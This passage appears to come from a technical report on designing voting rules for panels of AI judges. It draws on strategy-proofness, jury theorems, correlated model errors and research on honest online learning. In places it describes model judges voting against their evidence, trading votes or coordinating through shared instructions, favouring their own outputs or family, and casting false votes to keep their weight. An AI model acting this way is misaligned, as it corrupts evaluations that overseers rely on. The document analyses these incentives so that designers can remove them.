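The agents in Zhou and colleagues' test could look up what each report would earn, but a judge on a panel usually has to work out for itself that it cannot gain by voting dishonestly. The economist Shengwu Li proposed obvious strategy-proofness, a stronger condition than strategy-proofness, for participants who may find this reasoning difficult.

Ordinary strategy-proofness requires an honest vote to give a judge at least as good a result as a false one when the other judges behave the same way in both cases. Obvious strategy-proofness also covers cases where their behaviour differs, so the worst possible result of the honest vote must be at least as good as the best possible result of the false vote. If the judges act in sequence, this must hold each time a judge acts, for everything the others might still do.

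Bade and Gonczarowski (2016), in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, show that majority voting does not meet this condition, even with only two outcomes. Suppose the first of five judges wants the panel to accept. If it honestly votes accept, the worst result is that the other four vote reject and the panel rejects. That is worse for the judge than the best result of lying, in which it votes reject but the other four vote accept and the panel accepts.

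Bade and Gonczarowski also identify every procedure for two outcomes that meets the condition. The judges act one at a time, and each can either impose one particular verdict or pass the decision on. The procedure ends when a judge imposes a verdict, or when it reaches a judge that may choose either one. Unanimity works this way if each judge in turn either rejects the item or passes, and the last judge chooses between accept and reject. A judge that wants to reject can do so on its turn, and one that wants to accept loses nothing by passing.

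Unanimity is not neutral, however, and a neutral rule can be obviously strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship. To see why, let judge 1 be the first judge whose action depends on which verdict it wants. There are two cases:

- Its honest action when it wants accept always leads to accept. It then gets accept whenever it wants it, whatever the others want. By neutrality, it also gets reject whenever it wants it.
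- That action sometimes leads to reject. The worst result of honesty is then reject, so the best result of any other action must be reject too. The action it takes when it wants reject therefore always leads to reject, and by neutrality it also gets accept whenever it wants it.

Judge 1 is a dictator in both cases, so a neutral rule that gives several judges a say cannot be obviously strategy-proof in Li's sense.

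Consulting judges in sequence can make honesty obviously safe for some of them. Suppose a panel of seven consults {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and {7}, and each judge sees all earlier votes. If judge 1 has voted accept, judge 2 can make accept the final outcome by voting accept too. If judge 2 prefers reject, voting reject keeps that outcome possible, while voting accept rules it out. Honesty is therefore obviously safe for judge 2, and by similar reasoning for judges 4, 6 and 7, but it is not obviously safe for judges 1, 3 and 5. Showing the votes also lets later judges react to them, which can give judge 1 a reason to vote dishonestly.

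### How models behave when honesty is best

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested whether language models do better when honesty is obviously safe. They mainly used four older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, because they still made enough mistakes to study.

In one task, three models bid for an item in a sealed auction. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so each bidder does best by bidding what the item is worth to it. A lower bid cannot reduce the price the bidder pays and may lose it an item worth buying. Yet all four models tested bid too low, by $0.50 to $5.30 on average, for items worth up to $49.

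They did better when the price rose step by step and they only had to say whether to stay in. The average shortfall fell to between $0.10 and $1.20 in this version, which is obviously strategy-proof. That may not be the only reason for the improvement, since the rising price also replaces choosing an amount with a series of yes-or-no decisions. An accept-or-reject vote is already a yes-or-no decision, so judges may find majority voting easier than a sealed auction, even though majority voting is not obviously strategy-proof.

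The models' mistakes look more like a habit than a calculated attempt to exploit the rules. Before bidding, they often wrote that they would bid a little below the item's value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense in an auction where the winner pays its own bid, but not in this one. On average, GPT-4o bid between 82% and 88% of the item's value whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. A strategy-proof rule removes the gain from lying, but that cannot correct a habit.

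Explaining the rule helped more. Zhu and colleagues added a short statement that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, not how much the bidder pays. The average error, counting both overbids and underbids, fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Explaining what happens after a winning bid and after a losing bid reduced it to $1.29. Asking the models to think about what their opponents would do raised the error from $3.16 to $3.93.

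The other task was a school-matching procedure called deferred acceptance. Students rank schools, each school provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicants, and rejected students move on to their next choice. Students do best by ranking schools honestly, but the four models put between 1% and 8% of pairs of schools in the wrong order. Telling the models that a rejection only sends a student to the next choice cut the average error from 4.2% to 0.2%. In an obviously strategy-proof version, which asks about one school at a time, Claude 3.5 Haiku still gave 16 wrong answers out of 194.

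Newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were close to truthful in the sealed auction, and many of them wrote out a correct argument for honest bidding. But when the instructions were reworded to describe the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. In many cases it had carefully worked out the best strategy for the wrong kind of auction. A designer who explains a voting rule to capable judges should therefore test the explanation as well as the rule.

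Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, also found that a strategy-proof rule does not necessarily make models more truthful. Top trading cycles, a strategy-proof procedure in which participants exchange places, did not always produce more honest reports than a modified version of deferred acceptance that is not strategy-proof. Overall, the agents reported their preferences honestly much more often than people had in comparable experiments.

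The benchmark in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* is closer to a panel of judges than auctions and matching are, but its elections have three to five candidates, and it has no results for language models yet. It consists of 600 small elections under five voting rules, and a false ballot can help the voter in half of them. The paper gives three baselines for judging future results from models in that half. A voter that always votes honestly never finds a profitable false ballot, one that votes at random finds one 22% of the time, and a program that tries every ballot always finds one.

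A two-candidate version would come closer to testing Moulin's guarantee. With two candidates and five voters, all five rules reduce to simple majority, so a false ballot never helps. Researchers could count how often a model still votes against its assigned preference, then repeat the test with the rule that turns a unanimous accept into a reject. If false votes are common under that rule but rare under simple majority, the model is responding to the incentive. If they are equally common under both, something other than the incentive is causing them, and making the rule strategy-proof will not stop them.

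## Why a truthful vote need not be an accurate one

A strategy-proof rule lets each judge safely vote for the verdict it prefers, but a panel of truthful judges can still be wrong. The judges may have poor evidence, or they may all make the same mistake. A judge that only wants the right verdict may also do best to vote against its own evidence, like the jurors in Kattwinkel and Winter's example, and a strategy-proof rule does not prevent this.

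### Preferences and signals

Moulin's theorem concerns judges' preferences, not their signals (each judge's own evidence about an item's quality). If a judge wants good items accepted and bad ones rejected, its signal can affect its preference, because its preference depends on what it believes about the item.

Condorcet's jury theorem treats votes as signals of the right answer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, the theorem assumes that voters err independently and that each has the same chance, above one half, of being right. The majority of an odd-sized group then becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with its accuracy approaching 100%. If each judge is right 70% of the time, a majority is right 78.4% of the time with three judges, 83.7% with five and 90.1% with nine.

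These figures assume that every judge votes as its signal indicates. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, observed that most proofs of the theorem took this for granted. They showed that voting this way can be irrational even when all the voters want the better option.

### A vote against the evidence

Suppose three judges each receive an independent signal of whether an item is good or bad, and each signal is right 70% of the time. Good and bad items are equally likely, both kinds of error are equally serious, and the panel accepts an item only if all three judges vote to accept it. Judge 1's signal indicates that the item is bad, and the other two judges vote as their signals indicate.

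If either of the others votes reject, the panel rejects the item whatever judge 1 does. Judge 1 is pivotal only when both of the others saw a good signal. In that case the three signals are one bad and two good, and the probability that the item is good is

(0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.147 / 0.210 = 0.7

So judge 1 should vote accept, despite its bad signal. Under majority rule, however, it is pivotal only when the other two judges split. Their signals then cancel out. Given only judge 1's own signal, the item is good with probability 0.3, so judge 1 should vote reject.

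Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, used this reasoning to argue against unanimous jury verdicts. Judges cannot all ignore their signals. If they all voted accept every time, each judge would be pivotal on every item, so being pivotal would give no information and each judge would do better by following its signal again. In the symmetric equilibrium, a judge with a bad signal votes accept just often enough that the others gain nothing by changing how they vote. For three judges, this is 31% of the time.

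The table shows the results for panels of three, five and nine judges. Each cell gives the share of bad items accepted, then the share of good items rejected.

| Judges | Unanimity, judges follow their signals | Unanimity, judges vote strategically | Majority, judges follow their signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7%, 65.7% | 14.1%, 49.9% | 21.6%, 21.6% |
| 5 | 0.24%, 83.2% | 17.8%, 48.8% | 16.3%, 16.3% |
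| 9 | 0.002%, 96.0% | 20.0%, 48.0% | 9.9%, 9.9% |

Designers usually require unanimity to keep bad items out. But when judges vote strategically, larger panels accept more bad items under unanimity, and with five or more judges, majority rule both accepts fewer bad items and rejects fewer good ones. Feddersen and Pesendorfer likewise found that a larger jury can be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

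The strategic judges give equal weight to both kinds of error, and with three judges their false votes reduce the average error rate from 34.2% to 32.0%. But the designer considers wrong accepts worse than wrong rejects, and chose unanimity for that reason.

### How general the problem is

Unanimity performs badly here partly because no signal is very strong. *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026) argues that unanimity is not generally worse than other rules, and that its success in large groups depends on how strong the evidence against the side that needs unanimous support can be. Suppose that each judge finds an unmistakable fault in 30% of bad items and never in a good one. A judge that finds a fault will vote reject regardless of the other votes. Nine judges under unanimity accept only 4.0% of bad items and reject no good ones. Majority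 rule would accept 90.1% of the bad items, because at least five judges must find a fault to reject an item, and that rarely happens. Unanimity therefore suits a panel that checks code for definite bugs better than one that judges whether an essay is persuasive.

A third outcome can also restore honest voting. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds mistrials, or communication between jurors, to the model and finds general conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium. In these equilibria, unanimity does better than any other rule. For an AI panel, escalation to a person could serve as the mistrial. Suppose three judges must be unanimous to accept or to reject, and a person correctly decides the rest. A judge with a bad signal now affects the outcome in two cases: when the other two both saw a good signal (21% of the time) and when they both saw a bad one (37%). The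 second case favours a reject vote strongly enough that the judge should always follow its signal, whatever the person's time costs. However, the person has to decide 63% of the items.

People seem to vote this way. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, groups of three or six faced a similar problem. When the rule required unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence. The theory predicted individual votes well but group decisions less well. An AI judge that sees only the item and a grading rubric can hardly reason this way, because it does not know which of the other judges' votes would make its own decisive. A designer who wants judges to report their signals therefore has a reason not to tell them the voting rule.

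### Why this does not contradict strategy-proofness

The unanimity rule in the example is strategy-proof, but that guarantee assumes each judge has a fixed preference, and judge 1's preference depends on the other judges' evidence. Judge 1 would reject the item on its own evidence, but would want to accept it if it learned that the other two had good signals. It votes for the verdict it would want in the only case where its vote matters. Strategy-proofness makes it safe for a judge to report which verdict it wants, but not necessarily what evidence it has.

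Neutrality also helps with signals. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, study committees whose members all want the right decision but differ in competence. They report that following one's signal is always an equilibrium if the rule is monotone and neutral, good and bad items are equally likely, the two errors are equally bad, and each judge is equally accurate on both kinds of item. Under these conditions, every rule that Moulin's theorem allows gives judges a reason to follow their signals when the others do.

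Under a neutral rule, a judge learns nothing about the item from being pivotal. If it is pivotal for some list of the other judges' votes, it is also pivotal when all those votes are reversed. Any list of votes is as likely for a good item as the reversed list is for a bad one, so the judge is pivotal equally often for good and bad items. It can therefore vote as if it were deciding alone.

If judges are better at recognising good items than bad ones, this argument fails even for majority rule. Suppose each of three judges passes 90% of good items but also 40% of bad ones. Under majority rule, a judge's vote is pivotal only when the other two split, which happens for 18% of good items and 48% of bad ones, so being pivotal is evidence that the item is bad. Given a good signal, the item is 69% likely to be good if the judge is deciding alone, but only 46% likely if its vote is pivotal, so the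 judge should vote to reject. For these judges unanimity is the better rule, with an average error rate of 16.8% compared with 19.0% for majority, and it also gives each judge a reason to follow its signal. According to Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, Austen-Smith and Banks showed that whenever voters are equally competent, the best rule is the one under which honest voting is an equilibrium.

When judges differ in competence, following their signals can be an equilibrium even though another way of voting would be more accurate. In another of Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich's examples, two members of a committee are right two thirds of the time and the third is always right. Under majority rule, the committee is right eight times out of nine if everyone votes honestly, and no member can improve on this by changing only their own vote. But if the two weaker members agree that one will always vote accept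 and the other always reject, the third member decides every case and the committee is never wrong.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Honest judges can also make the same mistakes. Secret voting stops judges from copying one another, but it does not make their errors independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, voters who never interact still share evidence, concepts and circumstances, and these common causes usually make their errors positively correlated. Language models on a panel read the same item, often with the same prompt, and were trained on much of the same text.

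The entry also describes a tension between the theorem's two assumptions. If we group items by everything the judges have in common, their errors may be independent within each group, but some groups will contain misleading items on which most judges are wrong. Suppose each judge is right on 85% of ordinary items but only 10% of misleading ones, and one item in five is misleading. Each judge is then right on 70% of items overall. A majority vote of nine such judges is right on 79.6% of items, compared with 90.1% if their errors were independent overall. No larger panel can do better than 80%, because extra judges make the majority more likely to be wrong on misleading items.

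For each pair of his nine judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two always make their errors together. The average was 0.391.

A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of effective votes. If k judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of φ, the variance of their average error is 1 + (k − 1)φ times what it would be for k independent judges. The panel therefore averages out errors only as well as a smaller number of independent judges would:

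effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18

As k grows, this number approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so adding more judges of the same kind could never bring it to three. Five judges already provide about 1.96 independent votes.

The nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, and the panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items. Kohli estimated that the majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%, even allowing for some items being harder than others. The majority of three independent judges, each right 67.5% of the time, would have been right on at least 75%.

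The same pattern appeared on three other tasks, including AlphaNLI (choosing which of two explanations fits a story) and RewardBench (choosing which of two answers is better).

| Task | Possible answers | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Predicted for independent judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (the main task) | 3 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 3 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
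| AlphaNLI | 2 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 2 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

AlphaNLI and RewardBench, the two tasks with two possible answers, are closest to an accept-or-reject vote. The gap is smaller in percentage points on these tasks, but the panel still made about three times as many errors as predicted on AlphaNLI and about 15 times as many on RewardBench. The predicted accuracy may be somewhat too high, because Kohli sorted items by how much people disagreed about them, and some items may be hard for models but not for people.

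Choosing models from different companies helped little. Pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different families. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Unusually little disagreement among judges may be a sign that they share errors. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, show that even ideal panels often disagree. With 20 independent advisers that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, but at least two advisers dissent about 61% of the time. The paper calls an unexplained shortage of such splits a "dissent deficit". Easy items and unequal accuracies also reduce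 disagreement, so a designer has to account for them before attributing a shortage to shared errors.

### Larger panels and better-chosen ones

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the measurement with 32 models on MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. The panel had 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes respectively, slightly fewer than Kohli's panel of nine. By the formula above, 1.97 effective votes from 32 judges imply an average correlation of about 0.49. The comparison suggests that 23 more judges added very little, but it doesn't show that adding judges reduces the number of effective votes, because the two panels contained different models.

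Li and colleagues point out that the number depends on what the panel is for. They also measured how well the 32 models' votes reproduced the way 100 people had divided over each item. By this measure the panel did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people, and they estimate that even an unlimited number of similar models would match no more than about 4. A measure of how varied the models' deviations from the human answers were gave higher figures, from 4.2 to 6.5. That variety does little for an accept-or-reject panel unless it also reduces the majority's errors.

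Choosing judges carefully helped more than adding judges. Li and colleagues tested every possible panel of five and of seven on four datasets. In all eight cases, some other panel was both more accurate and more varied than the panel of the individually most accurate models. When accuracy was the main goal, replacing at most two members raised it by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points. When variety was the goal, the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy, while the models they replaced ranked between first and sixth. The strongest models' votes evidently overlapped. However, the researchers selected and scored the panels on the same items, so some of the winners were probably lucky, and the gains on new items may be smaller.

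### Weighting judges by accuracy

If judges err independently but some are better than others, the panel should give the better ones more weight. Suppose judge i is right with probability pᵢ on good and bad items alike, and both kinds of item are equally common. An accept vote from judge i multiplies the odds that the item is good by pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ), and a reject vote divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best rule is a weighted vote with weights

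wᵢ = log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove that some weighted rule is always best for independent judges, even when wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting are not equally bad or equally likely. They also show that under this rule, judges who want the right verdict have a reason to follow their signals.

For example, suppose judge 1 is right 90% of the time and four other judges are each right 70% of the time. The weights are 2.20 for judge 1 and 0.85 for each of the others, so the panel follows judge 1 unless the other four all disagree with it. This is one of the seven types of rule that Moulin's theorem allows for five judges. The rule is right 91.7% of the time, compared with 90% for judge 1 alone and 89.0% for simple majority. If judge 1's accuracy rose above 96.7%, the best rule would let it decide alone.

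Like any weighted vote, this rule is strategy-proof as long as the weights are non-negative and fixed before the panel votes. The designer can set them using a separate set of labelled items. If the weights keep changing in response to the judges' votes, a judge could vote falsely now to gain influence later. If the designer also raises the threshold because wrong accepts are worse than wrong rejects, the rule loses neutrality but stays strategy-proof.

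In Kohli's experiment, weighting the judges by accuracy raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI only from 72.0% to 72.2% and made no difference on the other three tasks. Part of the reason is that the judges were similarly accurate, scoring between 64.4% and 71.8% on MNLI. If a panel used those accuracies as weights in a vote between two verdicts, any five judges would outweigh any four, so the result would be the same as under majority rule.

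Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme could extract a third independent vote from these judges, but some weightings are still more accurate than others. Giving all the weight to the best judge would have raised accuracy on SNLI from 77.7% to 84.2%, although a designer would need labelled items to identify that judge.

### Taking shared errors into account

Weights based on accuracy alone treat every judge's vote as separate evidence. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, instead estimate how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together. Let Jᵢ be 1 if judge i votes accept and 0 if it votes reject. Their most general rule accepts an item when

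b₀ + Σ aᵢJᵢ + Σ bᵢₖJᵢJₖ ≥ 0

where the second sum covers every pair of judges. If the judges' tendency to vote together is the same for good and bad items, the pair terms bᵢₖ vanish and the best rule is again a weighted vote, with weights that allow for the shared errors. If the tendency differs, agreement between two judges is evidence in its own right and the pair terms remain.

The tests of these rules used six judges on three accept-or-reject tasks: whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is correct. The methods learned from unlabelled votes.

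| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Weighted vote, allowing for shared errors | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Rule with pair terms | 90% | 79% | 68% |

These gains are much larger than those Kohli found for accuracy weighting, but the tasks and judges were different, and Kohli did not test this model. He tried another method that used the correlations between judges. It closed about a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than simple majority on AlphaNLI, so allowing for shared errors does not help reliably.

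It can also make the panel's rule lose its strategy-proofness. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe a theoretical case in which judges agree strongly on good items, though sometimes on the wrong verdict, and lean only moderately towards reject on bad ones. For a very large panel, a nearly perfect rule then accepts whenever the votes are lopsided in either direction. If a panel of nine used such a rule, it might accept whenever at least eight judges agreed. With seven votes to reject and one to accept, a ninth judge that wanted the item accepted would have to vote reject. The rule that treats unanimity as suspect has the same flaw, but here the flaw comes from making the best use of the evidence.

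A weight can be negative even without pair terms. In a three-judge example from the same paper, judge 3 votes accept on about 98% of bad items but only 25% of good ones. With the probabilities given, the best verdict is always the opposite of judge 3's vote. Reversing the vote is sensible if judge 3 is merely mistaken, but a judge that wanted a particular verdict could get it by voting for the other one.

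A designer can test for this problem once the numbers are fixed. Changing judge i's vote from reject to accept adds aᵢ to the score, plus the pair terms bᵢₖ for every other judge k that votes accept. If this sum is never negative, the rule is strategy-proof. With six judges, the designer has to check only 32 combinations of the other votes for each judge. If the rule fails the test, the designer can use a weighted vote with no negative weights instead. In Balasubramanian and colleagues' experiments, the weighted vote that allowed for shared errors was only two to four percentage points less accurate than the rule with pair terms, although they do not report whether all its weights were positive.

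## Agreements between judges, copied judges and rewarded votes

A strategy-proof rule gives no single judge a reason to vote falsely. On a single item, it also ensures that no group of judges can get a verdict they all prefer by coordinating false votes, provided no judge is indifferent between the verdicts.

The proof uses only monotonicity. Suppose the panel rejects an item when everyone votes honestly, and every member of some group prefers accept. The members' honest votes are all for accept, so any false vote among them is an extra vote for reject. Under a monotone rule, extra votes for reject never turn a reject into an accept. The same argument works with accept and reject swapped.

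Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2010), in *Group strategy-proof social choice functions with binary ranges and arbitrary domains*, distinguish three versions of this property. The weakest version excludes only false votes that benefit every member of the group. The other two also exclude false votes that benefit some members and harm none. If no judge is indifferent, the three versions are equivalent, because any change of verdict either helps or harms each judge. Barberà and colleagues also report that, for rules with two or three possible outcomes, the weakest version is equivalent to ordinary strategy-proofness, even if voters can be indifferent.

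### Trading votes across items

The equivalence can fail with two items, which have four possible outcomes. Suppose three judges decide items A and B separately by majority. The table shows how much each judge gains or loses if an item passes, with a rejection worth 0.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A passes | +3 | −1 | −3 |
| Item B passes | −1 | +3 | −3 |

If everyone votes honestly, both items fail by two votes to one. If judge 1 agrees to vote for B in exchange for judge 2's vote for A, both items pass, and judges 1 and 2 each gain 2. Judge 3 loses 6, so the panel as a whole is worse off. Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, showed formally that trading helps the traders but may harm everyone else.

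Such a deal is fragile because judge 1 does better by voting against B whether or not judge 2 keeps its promise. If judge 2 keeps it, judge 1 gains 3 instead of 2. Honest voting on each item remains the best choice for a judge acting alone, so something has to enforce the deal. Judges that meet repeatedly and can see past votes could punish a broken promise. A company that runs two of the judges could write the deal into both sets of instructions.

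Casella and Palfrey (2018), in *Trading Votes for Votes*, set the problem of enforcement aside by letting voters hand over their ballots, so that one voter may end up with several votes on one proposal and none on another. One of their examples has five voters and two proposals:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A passes | +2 | −1 | −2 | +1 | +1 |
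| Proposal B passes | −1 | +2 | +1 | −2 | +2 |

Without trading, both proposals would pass by three votes to two. Voter 3 can give voter 4 its ballot on B in exchange for voter 4's ballot on A. Both proposals then fail, and voters 3 and 4 are each better off by 1. But voters 1 and 2 can now make a similar exchange, with voter 1 taking voter 2's ballot on A and voter 2 taking voter 1's ballot on B. Both proposals pass again, and no group can improve on this by trading further.

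Casella and Palfrey prove that some sequence of trades always reaches a point where no group wants to trade again. If groups of any size may trade, the final verdicts are Pareto optimal, meaning no other combination of verdicts would help one voter without harming another. If only pairs may trade, the final verdicts may not be Pareto optimal, as Riker and Brams had shown. Trading does not protect a voter like judge 3 in either case.

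The simplest defence is to give judges no opportunity to make or enforce deals. Each judge can assess each item in a fresh session, without seeing other items or past votes. The designer can also draw a new panel at random for each item so that the same judges rarely serve together.

Linked preferences can cause problems even without a deal between judges. Suppose a judge wants a dataset to include one of two near-identical training examples, but not both. If it expects the second to pass, it will vote against the first, even though it would accept the first if the second failed. Its preference about each example depends on the outcome for the other, so the guarantee does not apply. Removing near-duplicates before the vote avoids this problem.

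### Judges that are also contestants

Models on a panel sometimes judge items that they or their competitors wrote. A designer can exclude each item's author from the vote on it. The rule stays strategy-proof because the exclusion depends only on who wrote the item, which no vote can change.

Excluding the author from the vote is enough if its only special interest is in its own item. A filter that keeps every query the panel approves may meet this condition, since one model's success does not reduce another's chances. Exclusion is not enough if the models compete for a limited number of places or for rank on a leaderboard, because each model then benefits when its rivals' items fail and may prefer to reject even good ones. Under a strategy-proof rule, a model with that preference has nothing to gain by voting against it.

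One solution is to divide the models into two groups that judge each other's items, and to reserve a fixed number of places for each group. A model's votes then cannot affect its own chances, because its items compete only with items it does not judge. But with six models in two equal groups, each item gets three judges, instead of the five it would get if only its author were excluded. If the judges err independently and are each right 70% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls from 83.7% to 78.4%. The reserved places may also go to weaker items if one group is stronger than the other.

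Excluding the author can also turn an odd panel into an even one. If five models judge each other's work, each item has four judges, and no rule for four judges can treat both the judges and the verdicts equally. The designer can start with six models or call in a spare judge to replace the author. Weighted panels can have the same problem. With weights of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, removing a judge with a weight of 2 leaves a total of 5, so ties remain impossible, but removing a judge with a weight of 1 leaves a total of 6. The panel then ties 3 to 3 if each side has one judge with a weight of 2 and one with a weight of 1.

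A designer may want to exclude the author's whole model family from judging. Ansari and colleagues tested two models from each of four families. Judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, but this average includes each model's ranking of its own answers. Awuni and colleagues provide clearer evidence of family bias, because their judges never graded their own outputs. With eight models in four families, excluding only the author leaves seven judges, while excluding the family leaves six, which is again an even panel. Excluding a family can also change verdicts for reasons unrelated to favouritism. When Awuni and colleagues removed one family from an otherwise balanced panel, between 2.2% and 13.4% of pairwise outcomes changed, depending on the family.

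A judge that votes on its own item does not always help it. The judges in the medical study by Ansari and colleagues all favoured their own answers in rankings, but not always in scores. On a scale from 0 to 5, four models scored their own answers 0.32 to 0.67 points higher than the other judges did, two gave about the same scores, and two gave lower ones. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers. With a fixed pass mark, a judge this strict could vote to reject its own answer while ranking it first.

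### Votes that affect later votes

If a designer gives less weight to judges that often disagree with the panel, judges have a reason to vote falsely even if the panel decides each item by majority.

Suppose three judges decide two items, the panel drops any judge that votes against the first verdict, and a tie counts as accept. Judge 1's honest vote is to reject both items. Judges 2 and 3 both vote to accept the first item but split on the second. If judge 1 votes honestly on the first item, it loses its place, the other two judges tie on the second item, and both items pass. If it falsely votes to accept the first item, which passes either way, it keeps its place and casts the deciding vote to reject the second.

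A judge usually has to guess how the others will vote. Let q be the probability that both of the others oppose its preferred verdict, a the probability that both support it, and s the probability that they split. Let v be the value of getting its way on the current item, and F the value of staying on the panel. A false vote saves its place when the others both oppose it, loses its place when they both agree with it, and loses the current verdict when they split. It therefore pays when

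(q − a)F > sv

For example, suppose q is 60%, a is 10% and s is 30%. A false vote benefits the judge if staying on the panel is worth more than 0.6 times the current verdict. If the judge cares equally about later items and expects to decide 30% of them, staying for three more items is worth 0.9 times the current verdict, which is enough.

A bonus for voting with the majority has the same effect, with F as the size of the bonus.

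Milder penalties may have no effect at first and then suddenly give one judge all the power. If the panel halves judge 1's weight, the weights become ½, 1 and 1, which still give simple majority, however many times the panel repeats the halving. But if the panel also penalises judge 2, the weights may become ½, ¼ and 1, and judge 3 then decides every item alone.

### Weights based on observed outcomes

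If a panel later learns the truth, for example by running the code it approved, it can instead adjust each judge's weight according to whether that judge was right. Researchers in online learning, which studies predictions made one after another, have examined whether this encourages honesty. In their models, experts usually report probabilities and want as much influence as possible over future predictions.

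*Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) introduced a model of this kind, prompted by the website FiveThirtyEight, which weighted pollsters by their past performance. After each outcome, the algorithm multiplies an expert's weight by 1 − η × loss, where η sets the speed of learning and the loss measures the expert's error. An expert that wants to maximise its weight should report its true belief if the loss is the squared error, but should report 0 or 1, whichever it thinks more likely, if the loss is the absolute error. In the paper's example of the second case, one expert believes an event has a 49% chance and another is certain it will happen. They report 0 and 1, so the result is a tie, although their average belief is about 75%. A panel that allows only accept or reject votes loses this information anyway.

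Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, argue that experts care about their share of the total weight, since doubling everyone's weight gives nobody more influence. Scoring by squared error then no longer guarantees honesty. Suppose expert 1 thinks an event has a 50% chance and the others all report 0. If the event happens, the others lose a lot of weight, so each unit of weight that expert 1 keeps is a larger share of the total. This makes it best for expert 1 to report slightly more than 50%. With three experts and η at 1/3, its best report is about 52.5%, which raises its expected share by only about 0.006 percentage points compared with reporting honestly.

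Freeman and colleagues remove even this incentive by updating the shares directly. If πᵢ is expert i's share, ℓᵢ its loss and ℓ̄ the average loss weighted by the shares, the new share is

πᵢ × (1 − η(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄))

The shares still add up to 1. An expert's new share falls linearly as its own loss rises, so an expert that minimises its expected loss also maximises its expected share. With K experts and T predictions, the algorithm's expected total loss exceeds the best expert's by at most 2√(T ln K). For five judges and 10,000 items, this bound is about 254, or 0.025 per item on a scale from 0 to 1.

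*Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) also notes that the usual families of update rules do not guarantee honesty, whereas rules linear in the loss do. Learning is slower if the panel consults only one judge per item and never sees what the others would have said. Freeman and colleagues designed a version for this case, but its worst-case excess loss grows at least as fast as T^(2/3), however it is tuned.

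These guarantees cover experts that think only about the next prediction. For experts that look further ahead, *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) describes an earlier result in which reports stay within a distance of order 1/√T of the experts' true beliefs, where T is the number of predictions. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, achieve exact honesty. Before each prediction, their method goes through every past prediction, picks an expert at random for each, and gives that expert a penalty point with probability ½ + ¼ × its loss on that prediction. The expert with the fewest points makes the next prediction. An honest report minimises an expert's chance of a penalty, which improves its chance of being chosen in every later round. The excess loss grows roughly as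 √(TN) for N experts, so the average excess per prediction shrinks towards zero as T grows.

Komiyama and colleagues' method requires the true outcome after every round, and each expert must believe the rounds are independent. An expert that expects its report to influence what others report later might still gain by lying. If the panel uses its own verdict in place of the true outcome, it again rewards agreement.

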